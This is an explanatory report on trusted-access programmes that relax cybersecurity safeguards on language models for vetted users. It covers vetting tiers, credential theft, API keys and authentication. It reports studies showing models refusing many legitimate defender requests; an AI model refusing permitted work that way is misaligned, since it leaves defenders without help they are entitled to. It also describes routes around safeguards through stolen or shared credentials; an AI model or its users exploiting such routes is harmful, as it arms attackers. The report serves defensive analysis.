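# Trusted access credentials for language models: who verifies them, who may pass them on, and what happens when they leak

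## What is trusted access to a language model, and why does it depend on who is asking?

Trusted access means that the company that makes a language model lets vetted users do more with it than ordinary customers can. These users get fewer refusals, or they can use a model that others can't. As of December 2026, trusted access is used mainly in cybersecurity. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), and Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program. Both exist because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in.

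Suppose a hospital's appointment server has a published flaw. Patching it means a night without appointments, so the security team first wants to know whether anyone could exploit the flaw on this version with these settings. The team asks a language model to write a small demonstration to find out. A criminal who hopes to hold the hospital to ransom needs the same answer and would word the request the same way. Such a request is dual-use, meaning that it can serve defence, research or harm depending on who makes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step towards a patch or a break-in.

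A rule that uses only the text of a request has to treat the hospital and the criminal alike. It either refuses both, leaving the hospital without an answer, or answers both, including the criminal. Reading the text more closely doesn't help, because nothing in it distinguishes them. The hospital could add a line explaining who it is, but the criminal could copy that line.

### What models do with only the text to go on

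In practice, models have mostly been cautious with requests that resemble an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every prompt came from a defender. The three models studied, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Claiming permission ("I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side) made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that made such a claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the prompts to remove the claim, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

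Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authority with people trying to trick them, and they call this a failure. It is a fairly reasonable one, though, because a model that gave weight to such a claim would do so for anyone who typed it.

Models have changed a lot since 2024, but this problem remains. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities. Each task had three parts: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write a working exploit. Security experts gave each proof of concept a risk score based on how much work it would leave an attacker to do. The researchers counted explanations and low-risk proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but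 they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, including every safe proof of concept and some explanations. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hardly ever refused and succeeded at 59–64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

Saebo and colleagues also added a line of context to a subset of 50 tasks, such as that the user was doing a lab assignment or testing a client's systems under contract. Three of the five models tested barely changed their behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request and refused more of the safe ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had refused 54.5% of the risky requests, refused as few as 20.8% under one of the framings. Neither model got better at telling safe requests from risky ones. The benchmark probably understates how much legitimate work the models refuse, because it counts every working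 exploit as something to refuse, even though a penetration tester (someone an organisation hires to attack its own systems) may need one.

There is another school of thought, which would make the reading of the text more disciplined and leave the person out of it. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, show a pair of requests for identical actions, differing only in the preamble, where three leading models refused one and complied with the other. They would ignore the stated purpose altogether and score the technical content on five properties:

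- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer shows
- how far it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

This should prevent many needless refusals, including some of those for the low-scoring proofs of concept. But the hospital and the criminal get the same five scores, because the method scores only the request. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably deduce intent from the request alone. Their method can reduce the number of requests that raise this problem, but somebody still has to find out who is making the remaining ones.

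### Checking the person as well as the question

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), a workshop paper with examples from biology, proposes basing access on context about the user that is hard to fabricate, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. Wybitul argues that existing safety methods rely on context supplied by the user, who can invent it.

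In this framework, the model developer works with experts in a field to sort its sensitive topics into categories by risk, and assigns each category a check that users must pass. As the model generates an answer, a classifier (a program that sorts text into types) determines whether the answer falls into one of the categories. If it does and the user has not passed the check, the system refuses and states which check is required. When the classification is uncertain, the system instead lets the answer through with extra logging and review. In Wybitul's illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate.

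The argument for verification is much stronger for requests that models would otherwise refuse than for material they now provide freely. When a model would refuse anyway, offering verification leaves honest users no worse off, because they can accept the refusal, as now, or prove who they are. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, provided that the check deters nearly all adversaries. Requiring verification for material that is now freely available would hinder decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces and asks them one at a time, but every honest user of the material would have to go through the check as well. Wybitul thinks this burden is small for biology. Even a crude system that required verification for all questions about pathogens would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that a published safety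 classifier wrongly refuses.

Wybitul acknowledges several limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs. Classifiers make mistakes. Some certificates are too hard to get or do not exist in every country, which would shut out legitimate researchers. Tying real names to requests risks surveillance and leaks. The proposal is also only a design and has not been tested in an experiment.

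That list omits the problem of leaked credentials. Wybitul writes that attackers "would need legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". A credential is whatever shows the model's server that a request comes from an approved party, and people steal, lend and sell credentials. A credential has leaked when someone other than the approved party uses it. Leaked credentials become more valuable as the server gets better at keeping out people without them.

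### Who stands between the model and the user

Wybitul's scheme has a provider and a user, but real requests often pass through more parties. The hospital may never deal with OpenAI or Anthropic directly. It may instead buy a scanning tool from a security firm that built the tool on one of their models, which the firm rents through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI or Anthropic is then the model developer, the company that makes the model and sets the terms of trusted access. The security firm is a downstream developer, a business that builds on someone else's model. The hospital's analyst is the end user, the person or program whose request reaches the model. Amazon and the security firm are both intermediaries. Each party relies on the check made by the one before it, and the whole sequence is called a trust chain.

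An account is one customer's login. An organisation here is an administrative unit that groups people, projects and bills, and one company can have several. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, treats a firm's Claude account and its account for programmers as separate organisations, and approval of one does not carry over to the other. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the model, and it works for anyone who holds it.

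Trusted access relaxes a model's safeguards, which come in layers: the refusals that a developer trains into the model, automatic filters around it, and monitoring of how people use it. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, the filters accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, and the models themselves declined in the few remaining cases.

Removing the filters does not always make a model comply, however. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer filters off, because it was still trained to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test to highlight this difference,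 so we can conclude little from it about ordinary security work. But the results suggest how useful the highest level of approval would be to its holder or to someone who stole it.

### How the programmes came about

OpenAI introduced identity checks first and turned to cybersecurity later. In April 2025 it began requiring organisations that used its API to verify themselves before using certain models. According to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, verification required a government-issued ID, and each ID could be used for only one organisation every 90 days. A post on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, complained about having to hand over yet more biometric data that might end up with whoever hacked or bought out a "partner".

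Trusted Access for Cyber followed on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI monitored the model's use for suspicious cyber activity but expected the monitoring to interfere with some legitimate work, so it offered verified users a way to avoid that interference.

Anthropic's first step was much narrower. On 7 April, it gave eleven large partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A footnote to the April announcement mentioned a second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, for professionals whose work was affected by the new safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model. That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out on 16 April (VPNCentral,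 *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger coding and new cyber safeguards*). For security researchers, this was not quite Wybitul's strict improvement, because the programme arrived with the new safeguards and some of what it restored was work they had just interrupted.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), dated 14 April, announced that the company was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI introduced Daybreak as the name for its security products, and its account of how the two names relate has changed since. At one point it described Trusted Access for Cyber as the "governance model" for Daybreak, and later it described Daybreak Access as the Trusted Access for Cyber programme itself. The split into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red dates from 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a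 less-restricted new model* (2026) reported at the time that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

By then Anthropic had also changed what it restricted, and it now sells the same underlying model in two forms. TechSpot reported that in version 5.1, Claude Fable is for everyone and has safeguards that block some high-risk work, while Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

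The programmes stood as follows in early December 2026.

According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, organisation verification can now involve checking the business, a person's identity, or both, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Some models and features require this verification, but passing it does not by itself give trusted access.

In Daybreak, the Blue tier reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models. The Red tier reduces refusals on the newest general models and gives access to the models trained for security work. Both tiers stay off until an approved customer switches them on, and OpenAI forbids that customer from extending either tier to its own customers or other outsiders.

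The Cyber Verification Program has had three access tiers since 6 October: Defense Access for individuals and organisations, Red Team Access for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and Specialized Access for organisations that test critical systems such as power grids. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems (internal use). Work for customers or in a product they use (external use) needs a separate approval.

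Project Glasswing is merging into that programme. Its existing members are moving to Specialized Access.

### Three questions

Trusted access separates the hospital from the criminal only if the model developer approved the right party, that party is the one now using the access, and it is using the access for the approved purpose. If any of these conditions fails, the criminal is better off than under a rule that judged requests by their text alone, because his requests now face relaxed safeguards.

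A developer can mistakenly approve a criminal with a plausible company behind him, or turn away a hospital that lacks the right paperwork. The second mistake is easier to overlook. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the strongest tools. OpenAI has said that it does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It relies on objective criteria and know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the identity checks that banks run on their clients, but somebody at OpenAI still has to choose the criteria.

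Even flawless vetting would not show who is using a credential a month later. When organisation verification was new, Gartner analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew that criminals would get into a machine that is logging in and "just hijack the credential". A hijacked credential is harder to notice when requests pass through an intermediary. OpenAI warned in its April 2026 announcement that it may have a less direct view of the user, the environment and the purpose when a request comes through a third-party platform.

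An approved user can also misuse their access. A tester at the hospital might use the model on a supplier's network without permission, or a consultancy approved to use it on its own systems might quietly start using it on clients' systems. Because the credential and the person are both genuine, only the requests or their results could reveal the misuse. This is one reason Anthropic by default requires members to let it retain their data. A developer can also limit what the access allows when the end user is another company's customer. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a finished result, so a hospital using a patching tool receives patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit.

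## What does a model developer check before it grants trusted access?

Before approving an applicant, a model developer would like to know who they are, whether they belong to the organisation they name, whether they can do security work, whether they have permission to test the systems they will use the model on, and what they intend to do. Official documents are good evidence of identity and fair evidence of affiliation, and public records give some idea of skill. The developer mostly has to take the applicant's word about permission and intent.

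How much a developer asks depends on the tier. These were the entry rules at Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of December 2026:

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Evidence beyond identity | Cap on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | A description of the work | None by default; an individual's approval covers that person only | Two days |
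| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Proof of skill, which varies with the kind of applicant | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access doesn't allow | 25 | None |
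| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Analysing malware, reviewing code, responding to break-ins, checking patches | Details of the applicant's security work, if OpenAI asks | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses; a few individuals have it as an exception | Advanced authorised testing and controlled research on flaws | A separate approval, with no published list of evidence | None stated | None stated |

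The checks for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue look alike, but the two programs open different models. With a passport and a description of their work, an individual can get Defense Access, which loosens the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, for defensive work. On OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Daybreak Red loosens the safeguards, and companies can apply for it but individuals can't.

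### When one person applies

An analyst at the hospital who looks for bugs in open-source software at weekends might apply to Anthropic for herself. She needs a paid Claude plan and, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a physical identity document such as a passport or driving licence. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies, student cards or licences stored on a phone. She may also have to take a live selfie. She then describes her security work, accepts the terms and waits for a decision.

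The document and the selfie are good evidence that a real person of that name made the application, but no evidence that she works in security. Anthropic requires certificates and work samples only for Red Team Access and above. It tells applicants that links its reviewers can check for themselves will speed up the review, and it mentions bug bounty profiles, which are public records of the flaws someone has reported to companies that pay for such reports.

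A criminal with a genuine passport and a plausible paragraph about malware analysis could submit the same application. But he would give up his anonymity, and because Anthropic retains members' data by default, it could connect his name to his requests to the model. This probably deters many people, but it does less to deter someone who pays an acquaintance to complete the passport and selfie check, or who lives where the police won't pursue him.

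OpenAI's route for individuals is similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key. According to the article, the identity check ties a real person to the account once, and the key protects that account at each later login. Neither control shows whether the person is a security researcher.

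Both companies send applicants to the same outside firm, Persona. Anthropic states that Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie images, and that Anthropic staff can look at the records there, for instance to review an appeal, but don't copy the images. Because both companies use Persona, a forged document that fools it for one programme would have a fair chance of fooling it for the other, and a break-in at Persona could expose the data of applicants to both programmes.

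An applicant can pass Persona's identity check and still be refused access. On OpenAI's developer forum, a poster in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* reported that Persona's check succeeded every time, yet OpenAI kept replying that it couldn't verify the poster's identity or that the account was ineligible. The poster also reported passing Anthropic's verification instantly. Nobody has confirmed the story. Because OpenAI didn't say which reason applied, the poster couldn't tell whether to look for a better document or give up.

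### When an organisation applies

If the hospital itself applies to Anthropic, an owner or administrator of its Claude account must submit the application, using an email address at the hospital's own domain if it has one. The hospital gives its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying must also show an identity document and may have to take a selfie.

A registration number shows that a legal entity exists, and the email address shows that the applicant controls a mailbox at that domain. Being the administrator of a Claude account shows very little, since anyone can open an account and administer it. These checks should catch a stranger who claims to be from the hospital, but they won't catch a criminal who registers his own company and lies only about its purpose.

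OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes checks by both Persona and OpenAI's own staff. The organisation fills in an intake form, and Persona emails the contact named there to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of know your customer. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability, and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both. An organisation with Red still needs a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest model trained for security work.

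OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, but it doesn't say what its internal checks consist of. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Judging an applicant's value to the ecosystem is in tension with OpenAI's reluctance to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

Both companies examine one business and one or two people in it, but an approval can cover many more people. Anthropic lets an administrator add users later without a new application. For Red Team Access, these users must belong to the team named in the application, but an in-house team only has to give its name, leader and approximate headcount. Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation.

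So the employer vets nearly everyone who ends up using the access. This is probably unavoidable, and an employer does know its staff better than Anthropic could. But it means that Anthropic already relies on the approved organisation's vetting before any cloud or software vendor is involved. The caps of 75 and 25 at least limit how many people Anthropic trusts in this indirect way.

### Evidence of skill

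Anthropic is much more demanding about Red Team Access, and it publishes what it wants. A security firm needs one of the following in its own name:

- authority to assign CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to security incidents
- a recent credit for finding a flaw in that catalogue
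- an accreditation for testing, such as the one from the industry body CREST

A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its testing services publicly and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference from the past year, or a redacted contract or test report.

An in-house red team, meaning employees who attack their own employer's systems to test them, must prove to Anthropic that the employer runs a serious security programme. An ISO 27001 certificate would do, as would the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. The team must then show its skill through certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Instead of an ISO 27001 certificate, operators of critical infrastructure may cite a security obligation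 that applies to their sector, but they must also be listed in their sector's registry. A hospital that hires outside testers doesn't apply for this tier, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply.

This evidence varies widely in quality. An accreditation is strong evidence because an outside body has examined the firm, and a reviewer can look the firm up on that body's list. Anthropic asks for links of this kind and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. A redacted test report is much weaker because the firm has blacked out the name of the client, the one party who could confirm that the test took place.

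A developer can easily confirm that an applicant was credited with finding a flaw, but such credits may be getting easier to earn. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) announced that anyone could now use the general model Claude Fable 5.1 to discover vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. A new firm could in principle find a flaw with that model, report it, and submit the resulting credit to Anthropic as proof of skill.

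None of this shows that the applicant is honest, since plenty of skilled people have broken into computer systems. A better argument for checking skill is that it keeps out unskilled criminals, who would gain the most from a model that writes exploits for them. Attackers who already find new flaws need the help less, although it would presumably make them faster.

The list also excludes some honest testers. A freelancer can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual, and a one-person business can't meet the requirement for two certified testers. The business would instead need one of the harder proofs meant for larger firms, such as a credit in its own name. Individuals can't apply to Daybreak Red either.

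### Permission, purpose and promises

An application can establish who the applicant is, but not that they have permission for tests that haven't happened yet. Anthropic has in-house and government red teams confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. This confirmation is a promise, because a reviewer can't know at the time of the application which servers the team will attack or who will own them.

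For Specialized Access, the applicant must also show that it is authorised to test critical systems of the relevant type, and Anthropic reviews the application in depth with the US government. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and its cyber abuse policy also covers exceeding that permission. Neither company lists a signed letter of authorisation for each test among its requirements, although professional testers commonly carry one. A consultancy needs separate approval from Anthropic for external use.

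The evidence of an applicant's purpose is a description in the applicant's own words. A criminal could copy such a description, but it is still somewhat better evidence than a claim typed into a prompt, because it comes with a verified name and a contract. A reviewer can also compare it with what the organisation publicly does, and would have reason to question a request to develop phone exploits from a company that does no security work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* warns that incomplete or inaccurate answers may keep an applicant out, and requires members to answer further questions both before and after approval. OpenAI concedes on the same form that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on its other safeguards.

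Applicants also make promises about their own security. For Red Team Access, an organisation attests that it:

- runs background checks
- controls the devices its testers use
- restricts outgoing network traffic
- has its staff work from company accounts
- uses login methods that resist phishing
- replaces its API keys at least weekly

Specialized Access adds requirements for a single company-wide login and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic can enforce the rule about keys itself because it issues them, but it can't monitor a company's background checks as directly. These promises are mainly useful against theft and careless staff at an honest organisation, since a dishonest applicant will claim to meet every requirement.

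### Who gets turned away

In early October 2026 Anthropic published five reasons an organisation might not get access. It has since removed the list from the programme's page, so the reasons may have changed.

Anthropic may turn down an organisation if it cannot confirm who the organisation is and what it does, or if the organisation does not meet the requirements for the tier it wants. Anthropic built the programme for defence, so a company that mostly does something else may not be eligible.

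The other two have little to do with whether the applicant is telling the truth. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which an organisation operates, including the risk that someone diverts the access or compels the organisation to hand it over. For example, an honest security firm might operate in a country whose intelligence service can order companies to cooperate. Even if its documents were in order and its testers were excellent, Anthropic might still refuse, because the firm couldn't say no to its own government and nothing it added to its application would change that.

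Anthropic also asks who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it thinks they are more likely to pass capabilities on or repurpose them. However, the current rules for Red Team Access include a route for government red teams. OpenAI also asks applicants on its form whether they are a government entity or directly support a government's work.

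Anthropic and OpenAI have treated rejected applicants differently. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, and gives applicants who qualify only for a lower tier access to that tier while the review continues. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals, and its support staff could not override or explain a result. A ban on retries stops a criminal from adjusting his story until it works. But unlike a legitimate applicant such as a hospital, he can reapply under another name, so the ban probably hurts honest applicants more.

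Verification is hardest on users when the developer makes the mistake. In the same August guidance, OpenAI disclosed that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and withdrawn Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and emailed people about verifying again, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. OpenAI didn't say what the fault was or how many people it affected. The faulty check had most likely been too lenient, since correcting it took access away.

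A forum poster in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* reported having Blue for more than a month, losing it because of a technical issue, and being found ineligible after applying again. If the account is accurate, OpenAI was wrong either to approve the poster originally or to refuse them later, but an outsider can't tell which.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applications it received, how many it approved or refused, or how often it later found its decision was wrong. OpenAI's April announcement gave only the rough scale of its expansion, and Anthropic says only that high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. The requirements are fairly clear, especially Anthropic's, but outsiders can't tell how well those requirements keep criminals out or how many defenders they exclude.

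### Biology has separate programmes

OpenAI's entry rules for biology rely more heavily on institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. That fit is easier to check than a free-form description of security work, since a university or drug company usually has a public record of what it studies. OpenAI's listed requirements don't include the biosafety certificate that Wybitul imagined for sensitive questions about viruses.

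The contract is also stricter about insiders than Daybreak's published entry rules. The organisation warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use of the organisation's credentials that broke the terms, though government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. A laboratory that lends out its login could therefore face a large bill, which gives it a financial reason to prevent leaks.

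OpenAI has a separate approval process for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with a Business or Enterprise agreement can request access, and laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate route. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI considers biosafety, among other things, before granting this access.

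In September 2026, Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to open the program more widely, but its announcement didn't state any entry requirements.

Anthropic states that approval under its Cyber Verification Program changes only its cyber safeguards, and that its safeguards for research biology still apply in every tier. A vaccine maker's penetration testers could hold Specialized Access and still face the usual restrictions when they asked Claude about a biological virus.

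## How does an approval become access to the model?

Suppose OpenAI has approved the hospital for Daybreak Blue, and the security team writes a script that uses GPT-6 Sol to check every night whether newly published flaws affect the hospital's servers. The approval only makes the hospital's organisation eligible. Before the script can use Daybreak, somebody at the hospital has to switch it on, and the script has to request it.

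An owner of the hospital's API organisation switches Daybreak on for one project, a subdivision with its own keys and settings. A project owner can't do this. The change can take 15 minutes to take effect. No one can switch Daybreak on for the organisation's default project. OpenAI wants customers to confine Daybreak to projects that do only internal work, and a company's customer-facing software may already be running in the default project.

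The script then sends its request with a key from the enabled project, the name of the model, and a field called `access_programs.cyber` set to `daybreak_blue`. The other values are `daybreak_red` and `standard`. OpenAI's server loosens the safeguards only if the hospital is eligible for Blue, the project has Blue enabled, the key belongs to that project, and the model allows looser safeguards under Blue, as GPT-6 Sol does. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the ordinary safeguards would apply, because that model requires Red. Setting the field to `daybreak_red` wouldn't help a hospital that has only Blue. The field never switches a request to a different model.

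It's less clear what happens if the script leaves the field out. OpenAI says the request gets ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.1 Terra. But its setup guide tells customers who want ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Sol to set the field to `standard`, so the default may differ between models.

Enabling a project for the script does not give access to staff who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. For them, a workspace owner leaves Daybreak off for the workspace as a whole and turns it on for a particular role, such as the security team. This role setting does not give the script access. In Codex, each member of the team must also turn on a toggle before making a request.

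Some safeguards remain even when every setting is correct, so a refusal doesn't prove that the setup is wrong. OpenAI suggests testing the setup by asking the model for a proof of concept for a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

Anthropic's setup instructions don't mention a field of this kind. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company issues a grant to an organisation, and an administrator assigns it to a workspace, the counterpart of OpenAI's project. If the workspace meets the tier's requirements, its API requests get the tier's looser safeguards. Anthropic rules out the default workspace for the Cyber Verification Program and counts every administrator of the organisation towards the caps on Red Team and Specialized Access. If an organisation with 75 seats adds a 76th person, all its workspaces lose access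 until it is back within the limit. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns the grant to a role instead of a workspace.

OpenAI's field mainly prevents accidents. Other software in the hospital's project can still request ordinary safeguards, so the usual refusals will apply to a badly written prompt there. The field does not stop a thief who has a key, because he can look up its values in OpenAI's public documentation and set it himself.

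### Why an API key works for whoever holds it

An API key is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, software sends the key with every request, in a header marked "Bearer". The server recognises the key and applies the access that goes with it. The key doesn't show who is sending the request or how they got it. If a thief copies the key, the hospital may not notice, because it still has the original and its script keeps working.

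Keys are easy to copy because software needs to read them. Developers often store them in scripts and settings files. Anthropic warns against putting one in a web page, where any visitor could find it.

One remedy is to make keys expire. Anthropic offers lifetimes from three hours to unlimited, but Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will allow no API keys at all, and members will also need login methods that resist phishing. Red Team and Specialized Access already require API keys to be off in the workspaces that use them. (The weekly replacement that applicants for those tiers promise presumably concerns keys elsewhere in the organisation.)

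If the hospital replaces its key every seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, his copy will work for another three and a half days on average, which is plenty of time to have a model write exploits. A key from last month's backup will no longer work, but if he can still read the settings file next week, he will find the new key in it.

Departing staff can also take copies of keys with them. A personal Anthropic key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation. A key for a service account, which is an identity for a piece of software, stops working when an administrator archives the account. But an older type, the workspace key, isn't tied to a particular person, so a tester who left the hospital with a copy could keep using it until it expired or someone disabled it.

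### Which thefts the other methods stop

| Method | Theft it stops | Theft it doesn't stop | Requirement as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed passkey | Fake login pages, stolen passwords, remote copying of the passkey | Copying a session after login, or copying an API key | OpenAI: individual Daybreak members |
| Allowed network addresses | Use of a copied key from the thief's own computer | Use from a machine inside the approved network | OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber through the API, by default |
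| Workload identity federation | Use of a long-lived key found in code or a backup | Takeover of the approved software or of the system that vouches for it | Anthropic: recommended now for Defense Access, before API keys end on 15 December |

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps the private key and never sends it to the website. At each login, the device uses the key to sign a new challenge from the site. It ties the signature to the genuine site's address, so a fake login page collects nothing it could reuse.

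OpenAI tightened its passkey rule during 2026. In April, it told individual members using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection from 1 June, and it accepted passkeys stored in software (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). In July, Biometric Update reported that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. Yubico (2026), which sells such devices, announced that day that the requirement had taken effect, though OpenAI's current help page gives existing members until 1 October.

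The device must have a current FIDO2 certificate, keep the private key from leaving it, and prove its model to OpenAI when the member registers it. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. If a member no longer has a qualifying device registered, OpenAI can withdraw their Daybreak access, and they have to verify their identity again to reapply.

OpenAI requires two login methods, but only one has to be a qualifying device, and members can keep signing in with their other passkeys. If those passkeys work on their own, a thief who broke into a member's password manager could still log in without the device.

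The session after login is also vulnerable. The website gives the browser a session token so that it doesn't have to ask for the passkey at every click, and this token is usually a bearer credential too. Malware on the analyst's laptop could copy it, and Litan described a similar attack to IT Brew. OpenAI's stronger account protection includes shorter sessions and alerts about new logins, which don't prevent the theft of a session but give the thief less time to use it.

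In April, OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on (one staff login for all company systems) resisted phishing. Organisations must now enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red.

None of this protects an API key, since the script doesn't log in as a person. A list of allowed network addresses gives the key some protection. OpenAI by default accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from addresses the customer has listed, and Anthropic offers such a list as an option. With such a list in place, the thief can't use a key from the hospital's backup on his computer at home. But if he controls a server inside the hospital, his requests come from an allowed address and are harder to tell from the hospital's own.

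No authentication method prevents an approved user from sharing access on purpose. An employee could feed an outsider's questions into the hospital's own script, and the requests would still come from the hospital's address with a genuine credential.

### Replacing the key with a signed statement

Anthropic wants Defense Access members to move their software to workload identity federation, which it made generally available in June 2026. A workload is a running piece of software, such as the hospital's script. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes federation as letting software use an identity it already has, such as one from the cloud it runs on. The system that confirms this identity is called the identity provider.

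An administrator at the hospital first registers the identity provider with Anthropic, creates a service account, and writes a rule to connect them. The rule might let the software called "patch-checker", if the hospital's cloud vouches for it, act as the service account "security-scripts" for ten minutes at a time. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* sets out what happens when the script runs:

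1. The script obtains a signed statement from the identity provider. It names the provider and the script, and it expires after a set time.
2. The script sends the statement to Anthropic and specifies which rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the provider's public keys and checks that the contents satisfy the rule. By default, if the statement has a serial number, Anthropic also rejects it if anyone has exchanged it before.
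4. Anthropic returns a short-lived access token for the service account.
5. The script sends this token with its requests, and Anthropic's software library fetches a new one shortly before it expires.

The rule can set the token's lifetime anywhere from one minute to one day. The default is one hour, or ten minutes in the guided setup. Anthropic also limits the lifetime to twice the time remaining on the signed statement, with a minimum of one minute. If the rule allows ten minutes but the statement has only four minutes left, the token lasts eight.

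The access token is still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it. But a copied ten-minute token has five minutes left on average, about a thousandth of the average for a seven-day key. The hospital also no longer has a long-lived Anthropic key that someone could find in its code.

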